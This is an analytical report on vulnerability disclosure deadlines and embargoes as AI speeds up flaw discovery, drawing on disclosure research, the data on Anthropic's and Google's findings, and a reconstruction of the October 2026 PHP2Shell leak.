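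These figures assume that every user installs the patch immediately. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) identify three conditions for a disclosure window to work: attackers don't already know the flaw, the vendor can patch it before attackers find it, and users can install the patch before attackers work out an exploit from it. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* presents a later model in which users decide whether an update is worth the trouble of installing, and disclosure can be the best policy only when attackers can search for unknown flaws cheaply. If searching is expensive, disclosure gives them a flaw they would probably not have found.

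### Do vendors respond to disclosure?

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) tested the model's central assumption on records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus. It found that disclosure made a vendor that hadn't yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. If a vendor had a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day, a rise to 2.5% would cut the average wait from 100 days to 40. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects released patches faster than makers of closed-source software.

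This is good evidence that vendors respond to publicity, but the flaws weren't published at random, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of flaw that became public early. The study also measured when patches came out, and an earlier patch doesn't necessarily mean less harm. In the table above, immediate publication brings the patch forward by 120 days compared with having no deadline, but triples the total cost.

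### Rescorla's doubt

In the 2005 journal paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla questioned whether people should look for flaws at all. Rescorla had made the same argument on a mailing list the year before, saying that if a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw and tells nobody, there is no reason to expect break-ins from it, because attackers have to find it themselves or learn of it from someone who disclosed it.

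Disclosure therefore helps only if attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway, or if fixing it leaves them noticeably fewer flaws to find. Rescorla could not rule out from the data that people keep finding flaws in a program at the same rate for years. Rescorla concluded that if fixing flaws barely reduces the number left to find, there is no reason to believe that disclosing them reduces the total cost of intrusions.

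Thor Lancelot Simon objected on the mailing list that, in his experience, people tend to find the same flaws, and Rescorla agreed that the question needed more study. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) then argued that independent rediscovery is common enough to matter.

Other researchers looked for signs that the supply of flaws shrinks over time. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) examined seven and a half years of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers emphasise security. Of the flaws reported in that time, 62% had been there since the first version studied. Reports of these old flaws slowly became less frequent. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years, added nine years of data on the Firefox browser, and found that both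 became more secure.

These studies weaken Rescorla's argument but don't refute it, because OpenBSD gets unusually careful attention and a drop in reports can mean that people have stopped looking. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so those products had many more flaws than earlier searches suggested. This supports Rescorla's view that fixing one flaw changes little. But attackers can use similar tools, so it is much less safe to assume that a flaw will stay undiscovered if researchers say nothing.

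### Meltdown and Spectre

Deadlines are hardest to apply when many companies have to repair the same flaw. The processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre arose because processors save time by starting work before they know whether it will be needed. A malicious program could exploit this to read passwords and other data it should not have been able to reach. On 1 June 2017 Project Zero reported the flaws to the chip designers Intel, AMD and Arm. They had to work with the makers of operating systems, browsers and cloud services, because none of them could fix the whole problem alone.

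The group planned to publish on 9 January 2018. But Linux developers work largely in public, and outsiders noticed them making an unusually urgent change. Press reports followed, and the companies published on 3 January, 216 days after the flaws were first reported. In the meantime, several academic and industry researchers had found the flaws independently.

The long embargo gave the largest companies time to prepare, but many smaller ones learned of the flaws from the news. Embargoes tend to favour companies that already have close ties to the vendor. Intel later told members of Congress that it had not informed the US government's computer emergency team before the news broke. Even so, Project Zero gave the case one of its five exceptions, and Silvanovich says it will still consider exceptions for hardware.

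### What governments ask to know

Some governments want to learn about flaws before the public does. The EU and China require companies to report them, while the US process covers flaws the government already knows about.

| Rules | Which flaws | Who reports to whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Those that attackers are already exploiting | The manufacturer tells a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | A warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix |
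| China's 2021 rules | Any flaw in a company's own product | The company tells the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | 48 hours |
| US Vulnerabilities Equities Process | Those unknown to the public that an agency finds or acquires | The agency tells a board drawn from several departments | None for companies |

According to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act took effect in December 2024. Its reporting duties start in September 2026, and full compliance is due in December 2027. Manufacturers must also have their own coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy.

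China's rules go further by barring people from publishing a flaw before a patch exists unless the ministry agrees, and from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In 2021 an employee of Alibaba's cloud business reported Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, to the software's maintainers. The ministry then suspended a partnership with the company for not promptly telling the ministry about the flaw.

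The American board decides whether to tell the vendor about a flaw or keep it secret for intelligence or police work. Under a charter the White House published in 2017, it considers how many people use the product, how much damage the flaw could do and how likely others are to find it. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it must reconsider that decision at least once a year. The board faces a conflict of interest that an ordinary coordinator doesn't, because some of its members want to use the flaws.

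Critics object that any central store of unpatched flaws is a target. In October 2023, more than 50 security experts warned in an open letter that the EU's plans would give dozens of government bodies access to a running list of such flaws, which spies or thieves could misuse. Such information had leaked before. In 2015 Mozilla, which makes Firefox, disclosed that an intruder had stolen information about unpatched flaws from its bug tracker and used it to attack Firefox users. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, and the WannaCry attack used one of them to spread to computers around the world.

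The objection is weaker against the European rules than against the Chinese ones. Attackers already know the flaws that European manufacturers must report, so a theft would mainly help additional attackers. The national team can also delay forwarding a report if sharing it more widely would be dangerous. China's ministry receives reports of flaws that attackers may not know about. Private stores, including CERT/CC's case files and Project Zero's tracker, carry the same risk. Their operators can reduce the damage from a theft by collecting less. A list of products and dates is enough to follow up with a slow vendor and would be far less useful to a thief than a collection of working exploits.

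## Do disclosure deadlines still work when AI finds the flaws?

A 90-day disclosure window assumes that others rarely find the same flaw, that a patch comes before they do, and that attackers need time to turn a patch into an exploit. By late 2026, there was strong evidence that attackers no longer needed much time. Whether patches come soon enough depends on who has to write them. The rate of rediscovery is the hardest to measure, because attackers don't announce the flaws they find.

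### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Two 2017 studies estimated how often different people independently find the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart for the research organisation RAND, examined a stockpile of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the vendor doesn't yet know about. CyberScoop reported that other people had found 0.87% of them after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and only 40% after 14 years. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, estimated a higher overall rate of 12.7%, with 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for Android.

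The difference probably reflects where people were looking. Many researchers examine Chrome and Android, so they often find the same flaws. Herr and Ablon warned in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* that the length of the period matters too.

A yearly rate can be converted to a shorter window by assuming that the chance of rediscovery is the same every day. At 5.7% a year, the chance that nobody else finds a flaw within 90 days is 0.943 to the power 90/365, or about 98.6%. That leaves a 1.4% chance that somebody does, a little above RAND's own 90-day figure. The table compares the 5.7% yearly rate with a hypothetical rate of 20% a month.

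| Disclosure window | Chance of rediscovery at 5.7% a year | Chance of rediscovery at 20% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.4% | 49% |
| 60 days | 1.0% | 36% |
| 45 days | 0.7% | 28% |
| 30 days | 0.5% | 20% |

At the 2017 rediscovery rate, shortening the disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 prevents about one rediscovery per hundred flaws, which hardly justifies rushing a patch. At a rediscovery rate of 20% a month, the same change would prevent 29 per hundred.

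The true rate of rediscovery in 2026 is unclear. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no figure. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), many of the flaws the company had reported were duplicates of its own other findings. If one company's models keep finding the same flaws, an attacker with a similar model may well find them too. This is only indirect evidence, because an attacker may use a different model or search different code.

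Rediscovery may also happen early. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of it happened in the first month for both Chrome and Android. If that is still true, a 30-day window would prevent less than 40% of the rediscoveries that happen in 90 days. The constant rate in the table implies about 60%. Some people who rediscover a flaw are honest researchers who will report it, so the chance that an attacker has it is lower than any of these figures.

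### How quickly do attackers use a patch?

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compares disclosed vulnerabilities with observed attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that attackers exploited 127 flaws in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026. The monthly average rose from 10.5 to 18.

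Zero-days account for less than half of that rise. Mascellino (2026) reports in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* that they went from 8 a month to 11, with a jump to 22 in August. Subtracting them from the total leaves the flaws that vendors had already disclosed, which went from about 2.5 a month to 7. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may find it easier to have AI study patches and announcements than to look for new flaws. They offer this only as a possibility, since a count of attacks can't show how anyone built an exploit.

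Attackers still exploit few of the flaws that are disclosed. Monthly disclosures doubled during 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, but Google's group saw attackers use only about one in 431 of the year's flaws. The doubling also overstates the danger. Some open-source projects now assign CVE numbers automatically, and about 5,000 of the year's entries mentioned the Linux kernel (Antipov, 2026, *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей*). Google knew of no zero-day attacks using any of these kernel flaws. The number of flaws Google rated high-risk rose faster than the total, from 131 in January to 350 in August, but they still made up only 3% of disclosures (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*).

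The flaws that AI finds tend to be more serious than others. Half of those that Google's group judged likely to be AI discoveries let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of the rest. Google attributes much of the difference to researchers often pointing their AI agents at critical infrastructure. The comparison is incomplete because CVE records have no standard label for AI discoveries, and cloud companies often fix such flaws without requesting a CVE number.

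An AI research agent from Hacktron found one of these flaws in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and BeyondTrust released a patch in early February 2026. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more were doing so within a week. Google called such cases an early indicator and not yet a trend.

Stronger evidence came in November. In *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, Riley (2026) reports that Google's group discovered a server containing data stolen from victims and an attack system that needed no human involvement. The system compared popular web applications before and after each patch, identified the likely flaw, then wrote and ran an exploit. Two months earlier, the group had said that it knew of no fully autonomous attacks on real targets.

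Riley also recounts what followed the disclosure of two flaws in PaperCut's print-management servers, which attackers had already exploited as zero-days in late August. Security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day. Four days after the disclosure, a campaign that probably also relied on language models went on to hit hundreds of organisations. Silvanovich now treats the time between patch and exploit as zero, calling this "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior".

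Average times to exploitation are less alarming, but they can obscure early attacks. CyberScoop (2026) reported that VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, calculated that the average time from a flaw's CVE entry to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. An average of 80 days can include many attacks in the first week if others began much later. An operator who installs every patch after a month would avoid the later attacks but still be exposed to the PaperCut campaign.

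VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only about 1% of AI-discovered flaws, and one of its researchers said AI was helping people who study flaws more than people who exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). That was in July, before the PaperCut attacks. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks, but that rise doesn't show how many of the attacks began with a patch.

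### Can maintainers keep up?

Some large vendors have greatly increased the number of flaws they fix. Microsoft's monthly update fixed a record 206 flaws in June 2026 and then 622 in July. A volunteer who maintains a project in the evenings can't increase their output in the same way.

Anthropic's dashboard of the flaws its models have found (Anthropic, 2026) is the best public record of how open-source maintainers are coping. These were the counts on 2 November 2026.

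| Stage | Findings | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before anyone has checked it |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | The firms confirmed 6,009 of these as real |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 after an outside review and 3,225 sent directly |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports to which a maintainer has responded |
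| Patched | 629 | Includes patches from maintainers who never replied |

The numbers shrink at each step, but a group isn't always a subset of the one above it. Most of the 5,087 reported flaws skipped the outside review, so they are not among the 6,376 reviewed ones. A finding can also reach the last row without appearing in the row before it. Flaws were reported at different times, and one reported in late October had almost no time to be patched by 2 November. Dividing 629 by 37,966 gives 1.7%, but that isn't the share of real flaws that maintainers have fixed, because thousands of the candidates may be false alarms or duplicates and maintainers have never seen most of them.

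In May 2026 Anthropic had counted 1,596 reports and 97 patches, or 6%. By November the patched share had doubled to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch had tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers had patched 532 more flaws in a little over five months, roughly 100 a month. At that pace they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

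That estimate is rough because some of the 4,458 reports are false alarms or describe flaws that maintainers chose not to fix, and Anthropic may not know about every patch. Anthropic also removed duplicates from the November count. Still, a project that fixed every flaw within 90 days would have resolved everything reported before August, and these projects as a whole are far short of that.

The people reporting flaws are a bottleneck as well as the maintainers, because AI made flaws easy to find before it made them easy to check and repair. Anthropic says that human review limits how many flaws it can report, and that it and the six outside firms have confirmed many flaws they haven't yet had the capacity to pass on.

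### The dispute over Anthropic's figures

In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, discussed the programme through which Anthropic let selected companies use its Mythos model to find flaws in their own software. He welcomed the discoveries but found it strange that almost nobody had patched them, thought there was "something fishy about the data", and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details.

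Slow repair is a simpler explanation for the missing patches, and Microsoft's record updates show that AI-era software does contain many flaws. Anthropic also couldn't publish details of thousands of unpatched flaws without helping attackers. It now reveals each finding when its disclosure window closes, and posts coded fingerprints of the rest so outsiders can check them later. Schneier's complaint still applies to the great majority of findings, which remain secret.

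VulnCheck made more specific criticisms in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), which examined an earlier version of Anthropic's public list of findings, about five months into the programme. Less than 10% of the candidates had reached a maintainer. The dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, but the list showed only 202. Eighteen of the flaws had patches before Anthropic reported them.

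Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim at the time that 91.4% of the reviewed findings were real, because the list contained more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. This is weak evidence of false alarms, since Anthropic withdraws an entry when the flaw was already known or when an edit to the details creates a new entry. But the accuracy figure, which had risen to 94.2% by November, is easy to misread because it includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. The firms also concentrate on findings that look severe, so the rate may be different for the roughly 30,000 they haven't reviewed.

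Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, had a worse experience than the average suggests. Of five findings from Mythos, he judged one to be a vulnerability, one an ordinary bug and three false alarms. Five findings are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show how wrong reports create work for maintainers, who have to investigate each one to find out that it is wrong.

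Garrity's most relevant finding for deadlines is that Claude rated flaws as more severe than maintainers did. Among flaws that both had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for maintainers. Maintainers may underrate flaws in their own work, but they also know which parts of the code an attacker can reach. If Claude's ratings set the patch deadlines, many ordinary flaws will compete with urgent ones for maintainers' attention.

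The mismatch between 421 patches and 202 is harder to explain. Anthropic says it lists an advisory only after the disclosure window has closed and the issuing body has published it. That could explain missing advisories, but it doesn't obviously explain missing fixes. Garrity suspected that AI had written part of the list and that people had not reviewed it enough, but still thought AI tools were very good at finding flaws.

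### Anthropic's new deadlines

On 16 November 2026, two weeks after the dashboard update, Anthropic announced that it would shorten its deadlines for flaws it reports on or after 1 January 2027.

| Step | Until the end of 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a high- or critical-severity flaw | 90 days after the report | 30 days |
| Publish any other flaw | 90 days after the report | 45 days |
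| Aim to involve an outside coordinator if the maintainer doesn't respond | After 30 days | After 15 days |
| Share full technical details | 45 days after a patch | 30 days after a patch |
| Publish a flaw that attackers are already exploiting | 7 days | 7 days |

Reports already in progress on 1 January keep their old deadlines. Anthropic will agree a separate timetable with the vendor when a fix is slow to deploy, as in critical infrastructure, or requires a change to a technical standard. The new deadlines also don't cover AI findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, a free service that scans important open-source projects and sends the results straight to their maintainers.

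Anthropic had not always enforced the old 90-day deadline. Some high- and critical-severity flaws had passed it without a public report, and many of them presumably had no patch either. Anthropic gave their maintainers another 30 days and said it would publish the flaws after that. The delay may have protected users, but maintainers who see deadlines pass without consequences have less reason to worry about the next one.

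Unlike Project Zero, Anthropic will still hold back technical details for 30 days after a patch. Silvanovich argues that such a delay creates "a false sense of secrecy". The automated attack system that Google's group found supports this argument for popular web applications, where attackers check every patch. The delay may still be useful for obscure software that attackers watch less closely.

### Would shorter deadlines help?

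The vendors that receive most of Project Zero's reports gave it three reasons not to cut its disclosure deadline suddenly when it consulted them. A sudden cut could expose unfixed flaws while vendors were still improving their processes. Staff might rush to fix bugs with deadlines before more severe bugs that had none. A vendor with no chance of meeting the deadline might also stop trying. Project Zero therefore shortened the deadline gradually, over more than a year.

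Anthropic gave about six weeks' notice of a larger immediate cut to its disclosure deadline. Many of the people affected are volunteers who, unlike companies, may have no extra engineers to assign to a patch. Anthropic acknowledges that the change may put more pressure on maintainers. It promises to include guidance with each report, supply a patch or temporary protection where possible, and agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports. Some maintainers can also get six months' free use of its models.

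The pace of reporting can matter more than the deadline. Suppose a model finds 60 flaws in one project on the same day, and the maintainer finishes a batch of patches at the end of each month. The finder could report all 60 at once and publish whatever remains unpatched after 30 days, or report only as many each month as the maintainer can fix and keep the rest secret. The table shows how many flaws would be exposed under the first plan, and how many somebody else would find before they were patched under the second.

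| Flaws fixed per month | Published without a patch after 30 days | Rediscovered before the patch, at 5.7% a year | Rediscovered before the patch, at 20% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55 | 2 | 41 |
| 10 | 50 | 1 | 30 |
| 30 | 30 | Fewer than 1 | 17 |

At the 2017 rate, reporting slowly does almost no harm. At 20% a month, it is still better than publishing everything, but attackers would find two thirds of the flaws before a maintainer who fixes five a month could repair them. Fixing 30 a month would cut that number by more than half. Under either plan, faster repair helps more than any change to the timetable.

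The example favours slow reporting in two ways. It assumes that a deadline doesn't make the maintainer work faster, although earlier research on vendors found that publicity does speed up patches. It also leaves out how users could protect themselves after a public warning. But it favours fast reporting by treating everyone who rediscovers a flaw as an attacker.

Slow reporting also moves the delay to before the deadline starts. The deadline runs from when the finder sends the report, so a flaw can wait six months in Anthropic's queue and still count as fixed within 30 days. The 18 flaws that already had patches when Anthropic reported them show that others can find a flaw while it waits. A finder who reports gradually should therefore send the most dangerous flaws first and publish how long the others have been waiting.

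Sending a patch with the report directly addresses the shortage of labour, though the maintainer still has to check that the patch fixes the whole flaw and doesn't break anything else. Checking a patch will often take less time than writing one, but how much less depends on the patch's quality. Anthropic's dashboard doesn't separate reports that included a patch from those that didn't, so it can't show how much the patches help.

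For a company with paid security staff, the evidence supports a shorter deadline, phased in as Project Zero is doing. For a volunteer project, a 30-day deadline is reasonable only if the finder sends no more reports than the project can handle and does much of the repair work. A maintainer who still can't write 60 patches in a month may have time to tell users which feature to turn off. Silvanovich urges vendors to plan for protections other than a patch, such as temporarily disabling the vulnerable code.

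## What did the PHP disclosure of October 2026 show?

PHP is an open-source programming language used by about 70% of the websites whose server language is known (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). On 21 October 2026, its developers patched two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. They had spent ten weeks preparing the release in private, eventually with close to 100 other organisations. In the last two days before the release, a forum user leaked the flaws' catalogue numbers, one of the finders accidentally posted a video of the attack, and a distributor released the fix early.

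### Two years without a fix

The first sign of trouble came in 2024, when a PHP developer noticed a weakness in how the language manages memory. The developer was fixing a problem found in PHP's first outside security audit in years, arranged by the PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of the language's developers. The team suspected that someone could exploit the weakness but found no practical way to do so, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

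Every repair the security team considered had a drawback. Some would have broken existing programs, some would have given attackers a new way to knock servers offline, and some would have required changes to many extensions that other people maintain. The team made decisions by consensus, and work on the fix stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames it on consensus decision-making and a lack of staff.

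The team had no proof that the memory weakness mattered, and other flaws with obvious effects needed the same few experts. An outside deadline might have forced a choice, but the team changed its priorities only after seeing a working exploit. On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began auditing PHP as part of Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme for securing open-source software. Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to find a way to attack the weakness, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, and reported it on 11 August. In Barnes (2026), *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, Dusch, who works on security for the Foundation, recalls that everyone on the team agreed the flaw was real once they saw Calif's small demonstration.

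OpenAI reported the problem on the same day as Calif, and the security firm Wiz reported further ways to attack it on 24 August. OpenAI credits Wiz with discovering both PHP2Shell flaws independently. Wiz's discovery is better evidence of independent rediscovery than OpenAI's report, because Calif was using OpenAI's model.

Repairing PHP's code was only part of the work. The project publishes only source code, so distributors such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat had to prepare their own updates. Cloudflare and other security companies wrote rules to block attacks on sites that would patch late. The team also helped adapt the fix for old versions that PHP no longer supports. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud companies that the team didn't know how to reach.

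### Six days in October

*A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reconstructs the leak hour by hour. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) covers the role of Chainguard, a distributor of ready-built software. *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (CrowdSec, 2026) reports what the security company CrowdSec's sensors recorded.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October | One of the original researchers tells Chainguard that something is coming in PHP. Chainguard says it found the issue itself that night |
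| 17 October | Chainguard receives the full details and helps test the fixes. Amazon records an attempted attack |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers start circulating online. PHP moves the release from 22 to 21 October |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its proof of concept, then deletes it, but copies spread |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes fixed builds |
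| 21 October, 10:37 | CrowdSec blocks its first attempted attack |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the patches |

Sources differ slightly on two of these entries. Poireault treats 21 October as the original release date, while the Foundation says it brought the release forward by a day. A joint statement quoted in EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) puts the release at 13:40.

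The forum post contained no technical details and gave the severity as 10.0 instead of 9.2. But soon the security firm watchTowr publicly confirmed that the numbers were genuine, and an independent researcher worked out from PHP's pre-release builds which versions would contain the fix. The Foundation didn't release the patches immediately because distributors were still packaging them and many users would have had no easy way to update.

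Chainguard's experience on 16 October suggests that a well-equipped attacker may be able to find a serious flaw overnight, knowing only that it exists and which product it affects. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, says the company knew only that something was coming in PHP when it found the flaw with its own tools, a leading AI model and a basic prompt. This is Lorenc's own account, however, and he says only that some of Chainguard's findings matched the original report. His account also doesn't show how long the search would have taken without the hint.

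### Probing or exploitation?

Lorenc gave three reasons for releasing the fixed builds early. Chainguard had found the flaw and built an exploit with little effort, much about the coming fixes was already public, and several security vendors in the early group had confirmed exploits in the wild by Tuesday night, 20 October. He argued that disclosure guidelines allow early release once there is evidence of exploitation. Chainguard made the builds available to everyone, including non-customers.

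Nils Adermann, a Foundation board member who says he wrote its statement, called the claim about confirmed exploits false. He said the vendors had reported only people "probing, trying to exploit", and that nobody had reported a successful attack by the time of the release. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that the Foundation had also followed the supposed exploits circulating online on Tuesday evening and found none that worked.

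Both men may have been describing the same observations. A sensor that receives a malicious request records an attempt, whether or not the request would have broken into a real server. Headlines often fail to distinguish attempts from successful break-ins. For example, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) uses "exploitation" in its title for what its summary calls "initial attempts".

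Good evidence shows that people tried to exploit the flaws before the patch. *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt four days earlier, and *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw others. CrowdSec had blocked requests from 18 internet addresses by the time PHP released the fix. But it switched on its protection only at 10:13 that morning, so its figures don't cover the night before, when Lorenc made his decision.

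The attempt Amazon recorded is more worrying than the later probing because it came three days before the public leak. Whoever made the attempt had either found the flaw independently or heard about it from someone in the early group. The attempt could also have been a researcher's test.

None of this evidence shows a successful attack before the release, so Adermann has the stronger argument on that point. But the evidence doesn't rule one out, since a careful intruder may go unnoticed for weeks. Lorenc's first reason also still holds despite the objection, because if Chainguard could find the flaw and build an exploit that easily, attackers might have been able to as well.

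### What followed

On 21 October CERT-EU, the EU's computer emergency team, advised organisations that couldn't patch immediately to consider isolating their internet-facing applications. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. Other operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell that it had installed, none of which required knowing how the attack worked.

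Attack attempts surged the next day. In five hours on 22 October, CrowdSec saw 405 new addresses, 72% of which had previously attacked a different flaw. CrowdSec concluded that someone had redirected an existing fleet of machines. From Friday to Sunday, the number of new addresses settled at about 130 a day. CrowdSec blocked 10,073 attempts from 1,187 addresses over the first five days, but half of those addresses sent only one request.

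There were no mass break-ins, partly because the public exploits didn't work reliably against an ordinary PHP installation. Dusch checked several of the screenshots posted as proof and found that their exploits worked only on specially modified systems. On 26 October CrowdSec knew of no publicly confirmed compromise. It sells protection against such attacks, so it had little commercial reason to play down the danger.

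Two days later, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that hackers linked to China had used PHP2Shell exploits against targets in four countries, compromising 24 firewalls and breaching a network linked to the US government. Some attacks therefore succeeded, but this doesn't contradict the Foundation, whose claim was about the exploits it had seen by the time of the release. The title of SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes the same mixture of a few successes and many failures.

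There seems to be no public count of the servers still exposed weeks after the release. Greig cites an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that PHP no longer supports. Cisco's Talos research group estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might not receive a patch. Both figures date from the week of the release.

The October update did not make servers completely safe. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that on 19 November PHP patched seven critical flaws, one of which existed because the PHP2Shell fix was incomplete.

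### OpenAI's five-stage plan

On the day of the release, OpenAI proposed a five-stage procedure for critical flaws that affect many products at once. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes the stages. OpenAI said it had already found several other significant vulnerabilities and expected such findings to increase sharply within months.

| Stage | Who takes part | What they do |
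|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm and fix | Maintainers, researchers and technical partners | Assess the flaw, write a patch, and use AI models to look for ways around it and for related flaws |
| 2. Prepare protection | Selected distributors, hosting companies and security vendors | Adapt the fix to older versions, test temporary measures and write rules that block attacks |
| 3. Bring in governments | For PHP, several US bodies and international partners | Join the response before the flaw becomes public |
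| 4. Widen the circle | More distributors, service providers and operators | Prepare to install the patch once the plans are settled |
| 5. Support the release | Everyone involved in the response | Publish guidance and help operators install the patch |

OpenAI proposes three criteria for deciding who gets early notice: an organisation's role in protecting others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Comparable organisations should be judged by the same criteria, and the maintainers make the final decision. Each participant would receive only the details it needs. A network operator might get signs of an attack to look for in its logs, while someone testing the patch might need a working proof of concept.

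The first two criteria are fairly easy to apply. Debian protects many users and needs time to build packages, whereas a website owner protects only one site and can usually install an update quickly. The third is harder to judge in advance. Calif, which could hardly have been left out of the early group because it had found the flaw, posted the video by mistake. Chainguard released the builds deliberately because it judged the danger differently from the maintainers. No test of official participants can screen outsiders such as the forum user, who said they were unaware of the embargo.

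Under the plan, participants would reconsider the release date if attackers exploit the flaw, if details leak, if a public patch reveals it, or if slow repairs increase the risk to users. The first condition needs a clearer definition, because Lorenc and Adermann disagreed about what counts as exploitation. A confirmed break-in is much stronger evidence of danger than a single attempt on a sensor.

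OpenAI has asked maintainers and others for help with several unresolved questions, including how long a disclosure window should last, how to balance early notice against the risk of leaks, and how to repair old versions that no longer get updates. It has also asked whether governments or operators should use a flaw to patch systems they own or may lawfully manage but can no longer log in to. That could fix abandoned servers, but it would require keeping a working exploit ready, and a mistake could break those systems.

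### How many organisations should hear early?

Every organisation told early could leak the secret. If each one has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking on any given day, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak depends on the number of organisations multiplied by the number of days each one holds the secret.

| Who hears, and when | Organisation-days | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
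| 10 organisations for 70 days | 700 | 7% |
| The same 10, plus 90 more for the last 5 days | 1,150 | 11% |
| All 100 for 70 days | 7,000 | 50% |

In this example, telling 90 extra organisations adds only four percentage points to the risk of a leak if they are told late, but telling them all at the start makes a leak about as likely as not. This supports OpenAI's idea of informing more organisations in stages. The maintainers seem to have done something similar with at least one distributor, since Chainguard received the full details only five days before the planned release.

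The risk of a leak probably rises as the planned disclosure date approaches. PHP's secret came out two days early, and Spectre and Meltdown's came out six days early. More people know in the final days than at any earlier point, and they leave traces such as reserved CVE numbers and pre-release builds. Late notice may therefore add more risk than the table shows. However, a late leak usually does less harm because the fix is nearly ready. PHP had to bring its release forward by one day, whereas a leak in August would have left users without a patch for weeks.

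The PHP case can't show that an early group of 100 was too large. Nobody has established that the group's size caused the leak of the CVE numbers, and the video and the first hint to Chainguard both came from people who had worked on the flaw from the beginning. A smaller group would have left more distributors without packages on 21 October. Embargoes that hold attract far less attention than those that fail, so one famous failure is weak evidence of how often large groups keep a secret.

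### How long should an embargo last, and who may end it?

PHP's patch came 71 days after Calif's report. A 30-day deadline would have expired on 10 September, eight days before OpenAI reported further ways to attack the memory flaw, and a 60-day deadline on 10 October, a week before Chainguard was helping to test the fixes. The team spent some of the 71 days looking for every place where the same mistake occurred, and the November repair shows that it still missed something.

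Yet the flaw was already getting harder to keep secret. Wiz reported it 13 days after Calif did, and Chainguard found it after 66 days, with a hint. The maintainers still needed a long embargo, even though others had found the flaw and the embargo's main assumption was that nobody would. They had full-time staff and outside help, so PHP is a poor guide to what a volunteer project could do in the same ten weeks. If the team had finished the repair it began in 2024, it could have chosen its timetable before AI models made the flaw easy to find.

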